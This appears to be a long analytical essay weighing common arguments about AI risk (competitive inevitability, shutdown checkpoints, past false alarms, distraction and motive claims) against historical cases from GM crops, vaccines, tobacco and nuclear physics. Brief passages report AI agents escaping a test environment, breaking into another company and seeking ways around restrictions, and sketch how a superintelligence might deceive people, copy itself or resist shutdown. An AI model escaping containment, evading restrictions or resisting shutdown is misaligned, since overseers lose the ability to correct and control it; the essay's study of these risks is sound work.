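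Past behaviour gives some support to both sides. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 open letter asked for. But in September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped its test environment, at what it called "a real competitive cost". A company can therefore stop by itself for a while, at least when the danger comes from its own accident.

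### "We can always switch it off"

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, offered the simplest reassurance about an all-powerful, malevolent computer: "don't build one." Blake Richards, an AI researcher, and his colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would at first depend on people for electricity and chips, so it would want to keep them alive. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, which people would have many chances to reconsider on the way. Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks with Schmidt's into one argument:

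1. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, people would pass several checkpoints.
2. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down.
3. At each checkpoint, people can intervene.
4. Therefore people can prevent the catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues think people could no longer rely on any checkpoint after the first, because the later ones come once a superintelligence exists. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, and break into weapons systems. It would also expect an attempt to shut it down, and could have copied itself elsewhere or become so entangled with power grids that switching it off would do great damage.

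Five checkpoints are safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each has a 20 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all five fail is about 1 in 3,000. That rises to 1 in 5 if a single ability, such as skill at deceiving people, would defeat all of them.

The checkpoint before superintelligence is more promising, but it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then agree not to. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people will do either. New models have shown abilities that their makers did not predict, and companies under competitive pressure have reason to play down the danger. Pinker's advice also conflicts with "if we do not build it, others will", because anyone who thinks a halt is impossible cannot also rely on everyone declining to build.

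This division leaves out systems that can do harm but are not yet superintelligent. People did shut down the OpenAI agents that broke into another company, though only after days. A defender of the checkpoints argument can say that such incidents will be warnings that prompt people to act. That is plausible if harmful systems appear well before unstoppable ones, and if the people who see the warnings understand them. Schmidt himself had become more worried by 2023, mainly about people misusing AI.

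### Promises to contain organisms

Biologists and seed companies made similar promises about living things. Some of the disabled *E. coli* strains could survive outside the laboratory, and many Indian farmers neglected the refuges for Bt cotton. In the United States, industry surveys found that about a quarter of maize growers were breaking the refuge rules by 2008. The next year, scientists in Iowa found rootworms resistant to a Bt maize that had been on sale for only six years. Those plants had never made enough poison to kill partly resistant insects, so the design was at fault as well as the farmers.

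The clearest failure was StarLink, a Bt maize sold by Aventis. In 1998 American regulators allowed it in animal feed but not in human food, because its insecticidal protein broke down slowly in digestion and might cause allergies. Farmers had to keep the harvest separate and leave a strip of about 200 metres between StarLink and other maize.

In 2000 farmers planted StarLink on less than half a per cent of American maize land. That September a coalition of campaigners announced that it had found traces in taco shells, and manufacturers then recalled about 300 products. Two economists later estimated that the episode lowered the price of American maize by about 7 per cent for at least a year. Official advice to test grain for StarLink's protein remained in place until 2008. Government scientists tested blood from 17 people who thought they had reacted to the maize, and found no sign of an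 allergy to the protein. The attempt to keep StarLink out of human food had failed and the recall worked slowly, but the maize was apparently harmless.

GM wheat escaped even though Monsanto never sold it. In 2013, twelve years after the company's last trials in Oregon, a farmer there found wheat plants that survived glyphosate. Japan and South Korea suspended some purchases of American wheat, and investigators never learned how the GM wheat had reached the farm.

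Most of these safeguards relied on many people following a rule that was expensive or inconvenient for them and brought them little benefit. AI companies have the advantage of far fewer people to supervise than seed companies had. But the OpenAI agents looked for ways around their restrictions, which maize does not do.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that while a technology is young, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries, habits and jobs depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive.

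If he was right, "it cannot be stopped" is least true when a technology is young and becomes truer as it spreads, partly because people who believed it did nothing earlier. "We can stop it later" puts off control until it is most difficult. American farmers could easily have done without glyphosate-tolerant soybeans in 1996, when nobody knew about the milkweed, but within two decades most soybean growers relied on them.

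AI shows both halves of the dilemma. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn more from today's models, but these also earn large sums for companies seeking investment. Garekar judged major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident, in which case lawmakers would act only once the harm was known.

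Late control is difficult but possible. Manufacturers had been selling CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, for more than fifty years when governments agreed in 1987 to cut them. The agreement worked, helped by the development of substitutes. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. Late control is good enough only if a harm builds up gradually and people survive the delay.

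Collingridge himself advised people to assume that their decisions will turn out to be wrong, and to prefer technologies that are easy to correct. For AI, that would mean keeping older systems and trained staff in place, so that a hospital, for example, could keep running if its model were switched off. It would also make the last checkpoint more credible.

### How the two claims did

| Claim | Case | What happened | Was it right? |
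|---|---|---|---|
| "Others will do it" | Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Nobody broke the moratorium | No |
| "Others will do it" | Biological weapons | The Soviet Union built them in secret | Yes |
| "Others will do it" | Cloned babies | No proven case | Not so far |
| "Others will do it" | Gene-edited babies | One scientist did, and China then tightened its laws | Once |
| "Others will do it" | GM wheat | Argentina approved it 16 years after Monsanto stopped | Yes, but late |
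| "We can contain it" | Disabled bacteria | Some could survive outside | No, but they did no harm |
| "We can contain it" | Insect refuges | Worked in Arizona, failed in India | Sometimes |
| "We can contain it" | StarLink maize | Reached human food within two years | No, though the recall eventually worked |
| "We can contain it" | Experimental GM wheat | Appeared in a field 12 years later | No |

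The claim that "others will do it" was most accurate where rival states could hide their work. In the other cases, competition was much weaker than it is in AI. Biologists in 1974 were competing mainly for discoveries, hardly anyone would have paid for a cloned baby, and wheat exporters were afraid to be the first to adopt genetically modified wheat. The record of restraint therefore gives reason for optimism about scientists and companies that can watch one another, but much less about governments.

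"We can contain it" did worse, and the failures were cheap mostly because the organisms were mild.

Whether AI rivals could watch one another depends partly on hardware. The Soviet biological weapons programme could pass for ordinary medical and agricultural research, whereas training a leading AI model now takes data centres that satellites can photograph and that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could probably find a large secret training run more easily than a weapons laboratory, as long as leading models continue to need that much power.

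## "People have worried before"

StarLink maize got into human food, and apparently it made nobody ill. Someone who doubts the dangers of AI can add it to a list of scares that came to nothing, and argue like this:

1. People feared that some earlier thing, Y, would do great harm.
2. It did not.
3. The fears about a new technology, X, are like the fears about Y.
4. Therefore X will probably not do great harm either.

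People alarmed about AI reverse this argument. They say that experts once wrongly dismissed warnings about tobacco and leaded petrol, so the experts who now dismiss warnings about AI are probably wrong too.

Both arguments depend on the two cases being alike, which speakers seldom defend. A groundless fear of GM potatoes is relevant to fears about AI agents only if the two fears are similar in other ways. Some speakers may mean instead that most fears of new technology turn out to be groundless. That would be useful evidence if it were true, but someone would have to count how many such fears were groundless and how many were not.

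### Coffee and halibut

In a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to make sense of the claim that old fears about coffee are a reason not to fear AI. He considered whether people meant that most technologies turn out well, but noted that they also cite global cooling and overpopulation, which are not technologies. He also considered whether they meant that the world never ends, but those scares did not predict that everyone would die. He compared the reasoning to arguing that AI is a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

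Alexander then remembered an argument from his own side. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who warns about AI, had pointed out that a great physicist dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before another physicist thought of them. Alexander had considered this "a cute and helpful warning", but now saw that it had the same form as the coffee argument. One mistaken "impossible" refutes only people who are absolutely certain, just as one lottery winner gives you no reason to expect to win.

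Alexander considered whether stories about past worries work by reminding people of many similar ones. For that to be a good argument, the speaker would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored warnings, or the reverse. He doubted that anyone had done this and wondered whether anyone could.

### Rutherford and Szilard

*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) answers Rodney Brooks, who had just written that malevolent AI was centuries away. Russell replied that the time between an expert calling a breakthrough "impossible" and the breakthrough itself may be "measured not in centuries, as Rod Brooks suggests, but in hours". He added that this did not prove AI would end the world, and that he needed only a convincing argument that the possibility was more than infinitesimal.

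On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association in Leicester, where he recalled that Lord Kelvin had called the atom indestructible in the same city in 1907. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), on the physics blog Backreaction, reproduces the report in The Times. Rutherford described experiments that split atoms with a beam of protons. A single proton could release more energy than it carried, but on average the method used more than it produced, and he said anyone who hoped for power from it was "talking moonshine". Europhysics News (2011) notes that this is true of single reactions. Within two days New Zealand's Otago Daily Times had shortened the speech to a cable headed "A theory exploded" (*Splitting of the Atom*, 1933).

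Rutherford's biographer records a broader remark, that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough to sell it. The prediction was wrong, but the historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction cites, suspects that Rutherford did not believe it and played down the prospect because he dreaded what it would mean in a war.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, was in London when he read about the speech. He recalled decades later that it occurred to him, as a traffic light changed, that if an atom split by one neutron released two, each of those could split another atom and the reaction would spread. Szilard dated this only to the autumn of 1933. The historian Richard Rhodes put it on 12 September, the day after the speech. According to The New York Review of Books, Szilard most likely read the account in Nature, which appeared on the 16th.

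He had not discovered how to do it, either. Restricted Data, a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein, examines the patent that Szilard applied for in 1934. The patent's main example, in which carbon and beryllium exchanged neutrons, some of them in pairs, would not have worked. German chemists did not split uranium until late 1938, and Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable before then to dismiss Szilard as something of a crank.

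Five years passed between Rutherford's dismissal and the discovery that made it obsolete. He was right about the method he knew, but the danger came from one that nobody had yet found. The story is a good reply to people who conclude that something is impossible because particular methods cannot do it, but it does not show how often such surprises happen.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, recounts a later episode. Szilard had his fellow physicist Isidor Rabi ask Enrico Fermi about chain reactions. Fermi replied "Nuts!", by which he meant that they were a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent was not remote if it might kill them. The article concludes that even a great expert's first intuitions are a poor guide to drastic change. But Fermi's estimate may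 have been reasonable. Events with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten, and people retell this story because the chain reaction proved possible. Rabi's reply is more useful, since it would have been sound even if the chain reaction had failed.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of regulation often say that a precautionary approach produces many false positives, meaning action against harms that are not real. To check this, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that somebody had called a false positive. They found 88, which they reported in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), a chapter published by the European Environment Agency, gives the full list.

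The researchers counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if the authorities had suspected a risk and acted against it, for instance with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they defined as 67 per cent or more, that the risk was not real. Ordering more research did not count as action. For evidence they relied first on international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national ones, and only then on individual studies.

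| Class | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence is uncertain or in dispute | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | There is evidence of a hazard and of people or nature meeting it | 28 | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | The authorities took no action | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics dismissed one harm and overlooked others | 7 | Nuclear power |
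| Risk-risk trade-off | Action against one risk creates another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | The authorities acted, and the risk was very probably not real | 4 | Saccharin |

The American authorities made all four mistakes. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected leaf blight to ruin the harvest again, but the blight did much less damage than in 1970. From 1977 saccharin carried a cancer warning because it caused bladder cancer in rats, by a mechanism that apparently does not operate in people. Regulators were slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs and leaves the food safe to eat.

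The fourth mistake was the most harmful, and the harm came from the precaution itself, a vaccine. Early in 1976 a new flu strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the strain that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, and as far as scientists knew, a new strain had never appeared without causing an epidemic. The government vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. Officials stopped in December, after finding that a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, was at least five times as common among the vaccinated.

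Three entries concern genetic engineering: GM organisms in general, the effect of Bt maize pollen on monarch butterflies, and bovine somatotropin, a hormone that engineered bacteria make and farmers inject into cows to increase their milk. Hansen and Tickner classed all three as undecided. This was very cautious for the butterflies, since field researchers had concluded in 2001 that the pollen's effect was negligible. The general entry on GM organisms covers both fears that came true and fears that did not. There is no entry for nanotechnology.

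There is none for recombinant DNA research either, though the NIH rules of 1976 seem to fit the definition if a funder's conditions count as regulation. If such a famous case is missing, others probably are too.

### Objections to the count

In *Regulatory False Positives*, published in the same journal, Cox (2007) called the count an excellent idea badly carried out. He argued that Hansen and colleagues had labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. By such criteria even a non-existent risk can count as real, which might explain why they found so few false positives.

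The list gives Cox some support. It counts monosodium glutamate, the flavour enhancer, as a real risk, although American regulators class it as generally safe. But the list also has doubtful entries in the other direction. Hansen and Tickner left "mad cow" disease and its human form undecided, although the human form had killed more than 170 people in Britain by 2013.

Hansen and colleagues published a reply to Cox in the same issue. In 2013 Hansen and Tickner acknowledged that any such classification is partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but they remained confident that false positives were few. Among the cases they considered settled, they counted 28 real risks and 4 false positives. Another 32 cases were undecided, and if all of them turned out to be groundless, false positives would outnumber real risks 36 to 28.

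False positives are also hard to find because showing that something does no harm takes far more evidence than showing that it might. Hansen and Tickner mention that the WHO's cancer agency had only ever classed one substance as probably not a cause of cancer. Many false alarms will therefore stay undecided for a long time.

A more basic limit is that the 88 cases are complaints, most of them from a handful of books by critics of regulation. If courts upheld 4 of 88 appeals by convicts, most of those appeals would be weak, but this would not show how many convictions are wrong, or how many of all the people ever accused were innocent. Similarly, the study is good evidence that those critics' lists are unreliable, but it does not show what share of all warnings is sound, which both the coffee argument and its opposite depend on.

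The study also excludes alarms that did not lead to regulation, whether or not they were true. These include the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer, which later research did not support, and warnings about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women. False alarms can do damage even when they don't lead to regulation. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles. No government restricted the vaccine, but many British parents refused it, and in 2012 and 2013 more than a thousand people caught measles in an outbreak around Swansea.

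### Thirty-one warnings

The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to a fair count when he analysed 31 health warnings, on subjects from fluoridation to the contraceptive pill. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's 2004 book, the warnings came from an earlier researcher's collection of public controversies between 1948 and 1971. The collection was published in 1977, before the outcomes of many of the disputes were known, so hindsight had less influence on which warnings were included.

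Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share of valid warnings could be anywhere from about 40 to 75 per cent. They were also all warnings that had become public controversies, and there is no record of how many others went unnoticed. Still, the results don't support the view that nearly all alarms are false, or that nearly all are true. The verdicts here are also open to dispute. Mazur counted the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner listed it as undecided.

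Mazur also looked for early signs of which warnings to believe. Valid warnings more often began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, and false ones with a government agency or campaign group. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they did not appear amid other health scares. The amount and tone of news coverage did not indicate whether a warning was true.

The rule about sources has exceptions. Rachel Carson wrote *Silent Spring*, her warning about the pesticide DDT, as a journalist and citizen. Losey's report on monarch caterpillars was ordinary research, and GM corn pollen turned out not to be the threat it suggested. But the rule does fit Pusztai, who announced his findings about GM potatoes on television before publishing them.

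### What each mistake costs

Even a perfect count of past warnings would not settle how to respond to the next one. Kaivanto (2025) argues that a sensible policy must take into account both the loss from blocking something harmless and the damage from allowing something harmful. He thinks moderate versions of the precautionary principle and its rival, the "innovation principle", agree on this.

The swine flu programme shows how such a calculation works. It cost about 224 million dollars, of which some 100 million went on lawsuits. The 1957 flu epidemic killed about 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country 7 billion dollars. Counting only the money, and assuming the vaccine would have prevented all of a similar loss, the programme was worth its cost if the chance of an epidemic was above about 3 per cent. If the vaccine would have prevented only half the loss, the chance had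 to be above about 6 per cent. The decision was a false positive, but it was not obviously foolish on the evidence of early 1976.

One member of the advisory committee suggested a third option: making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others feared that distribution would then take too long. As it turned out, storing the vaccine would have spared the people it made ill.

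### Technopanics

Some writers think that alarm about new technology is a habit with known causes, and that people should discount it. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued this in a 2013 law-journal article about "technopanics", his term for intense public and political reactions to a new medium or device, especially one that young people use. His examples include comic books, video games and the fear of sexual predators on social networks. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for juvenile crime, the US Senate held hearings, and publishers adopted a strict code. In 2012 the researcher Carol Tilley showed from Wertham's own papers that he had distorted his evidence. Thierer attributes panics partly to nostalgia and the appeal of bad news, and thinks that people usually adapt eventually.

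The Kenyan scholar Calestous Juma examined several centuries of disputes over innovations, from coffee to GM crops, in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). He concluded that people mostly fear losing something, such as income or a way of life, rather than novelty itself. American dairy farmers persuaded Congress to tax margarine in 1886. In 1942 the American musicians' union stopped its members from making records because it expected recordings to replace live players. Many musicians did lose their living to recorded music, so the union's fear was justified, though few people would now want to give up records.

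Lists of past panics consist mainly of things people still use and like, because technologies that deserved the alarm tend to disappear. These lists leave out the X-ray machines that shoe shops began using in the 1920s to check the fit of customers' shoes, and the radium water that companies sold as a tonic in the same decade.

The psychological explanation can also be reversed. As Alexander notes, one can just as well say that people are biased towards ignoring problems that are frightening to think about or expensive to fix. Either bias may be real, but to know which to correct for, people would again need to know which mistake is more common.

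### Surviving so far

A bolder version of the false alarm argument is that people have always predicted the end of the world and the world is still here. Some philosophers conclude that our survival is no evidence of safety, because extinction would have left nobody to observe it.

John Leslie offered a counterexample in which fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but should still suspect that they meant to miss.

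Even if Leslie is right, a short run of survival is weak evidence. Suppose a nuclear war would kill everyone. If the risk of one were 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving the 80 years since 1945 would be 92 per cent, and if it were 1 per cent a year, 45 per cent. Survival therefore favours the lower risk by only about two to one, and if Leslie is wrong, it favours neither.

Longer records are better evidence, but only about the dangers that existed throughout them. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated from humanity's 200,000 years of survival that the chance of natural causes wiping people out in any one year is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. That limit covers asteroids and volcanoes but not anything people have recently built. The account of Fermi on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies makes a similar point. The fact that the Earth had never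 blown up in a chain reaction is a weak defense of his "Nuts!", because engineers can arrange atoms to split on purpose.

The historical record is a fairer test of warnings about catastrophes that leave survivors than of warnings about extinction. Alexander points out that many warnings of mass death have come true, such as those about the Second World War and AIDS.

### GPT-2 and the 2024 elections

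AI has had false alarms of its own. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. Newspapers reported that the company thought the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI then published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People who think AI companies exaggerate have cited the episode ever since.

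The fear about GPT-2 itself was not borne out. The delay does not explain why, because two graduate students had published their own copy of the full-sized model that August, and anyone who wanted to misuse it could have. But OpenAI had also worried about where such models were heading. By May 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news sites, had identified more than 1,200 sites that published AI-written news with little human oversight. Many seem to exist to make money from advertising, and there is much less evidence that they change what people believe.

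Fears about elections peaked in 2024, when countries with about half the world's people held votes. That January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The same month, calls imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The expected flood of deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images made with AI) did not follow. The Alan Turing Institute in London found only 27 pieces of AI-made content that spread widely during that summer's British, French and European Parliament elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive and that the others could have been imitated cheaply without AI.

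Precautions explain little of this. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused about 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote, but people could download other image generators that had no such limits. This conclusion applies only to 2024, because the tools have improved greatly since.

A less publicised warning about deepfakes proved more accurate. When the videos first appeared in late 2017, journalists warned that men would use the method to put women's faces into pornography without their consent. In 2019 the company Deeptrace reported that 96 per cent of the deepfake videos it had found online were pornographic. Deepfakes would have seemed a false alarm to anyone who looked only at the 2024 elections.

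| Alarm about AI | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People misuse GPT-2 on a large scale | Little sign of it, though anyone could download the model | Not borne out |
| Machine-written text spreads across the web | Later models made it common | Borne out |
| Deepfakes swamp the 2024 elections | Some attempts, few of them widely seen | Not borne out |
| People make pornographic deepfakes of women without consent | They made up most of the early videos | Borne out |

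Two of these four alarms came true, but people still talk about all four, so they are no fairer a sample than coffee.

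## "It is a distraction" and arguments from motive

Critics can object to a warning without disputing that it will come true, by saying that it crowds out a more important worry or that the people giving it have something to gain. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) makes both objections, arguing that AI insiders who warn of extinction are really asking for investment and that their fantasy distracts from the damage AI already does. Researchers can test whether one worry crowds out another by measuring where attention and money go. A speaker's motives bear only on how far to trust the speaker, since someone with a bad motive can still be right.

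### The distraction argument

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* complained that doomsday talk was dominating debates about AI. In their view it spurred countries to compete, which brought technology companies investment and weakened the case for regulating them. They also said it let a narrow group of executives and technologists run the discussion. The same month, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru told a digital rights conference that talk of AI as an existential risk was a "diversion tactic". *It's time to talk about the real AI risks* (Ryan-Mosley, 2023) reports that Gebru blamed this talk on people who had invested billions in AI companies. She wanted people to discuss harms such as the environmental damage from large models and the trauma of low-paid workers who had made ChatGPT's output less toxic.

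Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument like this, slightly condensed:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

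They doubt every part of the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Executives have long dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy too, usually by playing down the risks. Whistleblowers alleged in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety problems to regulators, which would be odd if the company wanted people to talk about danger.

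The second premise assumes that attention to one harm must reduce attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that Google searches about AI ethics held steady or rose as talk of extinction increased, and that organisations working on present harms kept their funding. They concede that some trade-offs exist. A team removing biased material from training data, for example, may do nothing to keep a future system under control.

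Both sides cite a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that the bill covered models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", and report critics' complaint that such proposals steer American debate away from present problems. Swoboda and colleagues reply that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, partly because it overlooked the risks of smaller models, and signed several others on deepfakes and fake content. The veto shows that the warnings did not win over the governor, but nobody has tried to estimate how many bills on present harms legislators would have passed if they had not spent months on SB 1047.

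Even a sound distraction argument would not show that the danger is unreal, because real dangers also take up legislators' time. The word "distraction" also assumes that present harms matter more. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price takes that as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. Many experts put the danger from AI far higher, and if they are right, someone could argue that present harms are the distraction.

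### What the experiments measured

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim on the public between February and June 2024. There were 10,800 participants, all Americans except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the sets would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

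The headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

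*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the study to support a stronger view, that alarm about one danger usually adds to alarm about others. The first experiment fits this view, since the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to do immediate harm. But the effect was smaller in the third experiment and no longer significant after correction.

Participants saw only a few headlines, far less than years of news coverage, and they were paid volunteers on a survey site. They also rated each harm on its own scale, so they could mark every harm as serious, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the study leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which is where critics such as Nature's editors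 expected the damage.

The evidence about institutions is mostly anecdotal. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, observes that earlier official documents, such as one from the European Commission in 2021, did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech, praised the voluntary rules of American companies moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. This sequence doesn't show that one event caused the next. The Act that passed in 2024 still banned some present uses, such as social scoring, and set rules for AI in hiring and policing. When the Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone some of these rules, it cited costs to business and missing technical standards. Worry about European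 competitiveness explains the proposal better than worry about extinction does.

### Did the famous fears hide the real ones?

In each of the older debates, a dramatic fear got more publicity than a harm that turned out to be real. The fear may have drawn attention away from the harm, or the harm may have been dull enough to be neglected anyway. Good evidence that the fear drew attention away would be a record of someone dropping the harm as a subject to take up the fear, or a case where attention to the harm rose once the fear had faded.

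Little besides the timing suggests that grey goo distracted people from the toxicity of nanoparticles. Grey goo was most famous between 2000 and 2004, and nobody compared nanotubes with asbestos in mice as Poland's team did until 2008. But in April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, and that June the government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, which wrote mostly about particles. Fear of grey goo may therefore have helped to draw attention to the risks of particles. Swierstra judged that public attention went almost entirely to toxicity and the environment, which suggests that grey goo did not draw attention away from them for long.

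Fears about eating GM food got far more publicity than resistant weeds or the power of seed companies. Yet alarm about food was loudest in Europe, while weeds were most neglected in the United States, where shoppers worried less. American regulators required refuges to slow resistance in insects but had no comparable rule for weeds in the early years. This comparison counts against the claim that fears about food drew attention away from weeds, but only moderately, because European farmers grew hardly any herbicide-tolerant crops and so had little of the weed problem to neglect. American officials did examine concentration in the seed market, though they allowed most of it. Monsanto abandoned a bid for the country's leading cotton-seed company in 1999 after a long antitrust review, then bought it in 2007 on condition that it sold some other businesses.

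The best evidence of displacement comes from Asilomar, because the organisers' decision to leave out biological weapons is on record. But the working group that warned about weapons met only because of the fear of laboratory accidents. Berg and the other organisers felt powerless over germ warfare, so they would probably have avoided the subject even with an extra week.

### Manufactured doubt

Suspicion of motives has a strong historical basis. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss research on the dangers of smoking. As Kayser-Bril recounts, they decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly. In a 1969 memo, a tobacco company summed up the policy as "Doubt is our product". The public learned the details decades later, when lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of internal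 documents.

Chemical companies hid evidence as well as disputing it. In the early 1970s, makers of vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, learned from Italian experiments that it caused cancer in rats. American manufacturers had agreed to keep the results confidential, and did not mention them when they met federal health officials in July 1973. Six months later, B.F. Goodrich announced that workers at its Kentucky plant had died of a rare liver cancer.

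Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited reputable scientists, media experts and politicians to defend their products. They suspect that such campaigns partly explain why critics' lists of supposed false alarms contain so many real risks. The tobacco companies were exposed by their own files, which showed that they knew more than they admitted, and not by their wording, since honest and paid sceptics may both say "more research is needed".

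Nobody has produced comparable files showing that AI executives privately dismiss the dangers they describe in public. Kayser-Bril doubts that they planned the strategy at a secret meeting and thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked. Some early evidence suggests sincerity. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In an email that May, which Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public, he wondered whether anyone could stop people from developing AI. But he was writing to Musk, who already feared AI and whose support he wanted, so he had a reason to sound worried even in private.

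The tobacco and chemical companies all claimed that their products were safer than they were. Their history gives more reason to distrust reassurance from people who profit from AI than to distrust their warnings. Kayser-Bril himself calls the AI companies' strategy "radically new" and notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks.

### When a speaker's interest is evidence

A speaker's interest matters because it affects how likely they are to make a claim when it is false. As an invented example, suppose that 30 of every 100 new products are dangerous and that every company either warns the public about its product or reassures them.

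| Company | Warns if the product is dangerous | Warns if it is harmless | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses money by warning | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |
| Gains money by warning | 40% | 30% | 36% | 27% |

A company's warning about its own product is strong evidence of danger if it goes against the company's interest, because companies seldom give such warnings without cause. Reassurance that serves the company's interest is weak evidence of safety because nearly every company offers it. A warning that is also good advertising might raise the estimated chance of danger only from, say, 30 to 36 per cent. A selfish motive is a reason to give a warning little weight, but it is not evidence that the product is safe.

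The engineer Roger Boisjoly gave a warning that went against his own interests. He worked for Thiokol, which made the boosters for the space shuttle Challenger, and Price recounts that he wrote to his managers about the seals six months before the shuttle exploded in 1986. On the eve of the launch, the managers first recommended a delay, then overruled their engineers when NASA objected. Price concludes that people assessing a risk should ignore attacks on a messenger's character unless they bear on the credibility of the advice.

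Boisjoly was right, but others whose warnings harmed their own interests were wrong. The biologists who called for the 1974 moratorium were delaying work in their own field, and the accidents they feared did not happen. Pusztai's employer suspended him over a warning about GM potatoes that his data did not support, though he may not have expected to be punished. Reassurances from people who stood to gain have also been both right and wrong. Monsanto had every reason to call its products harmless, and so far it has been right about the safety of the food but wrong about the weeds.

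### Who gains from warnings about AI

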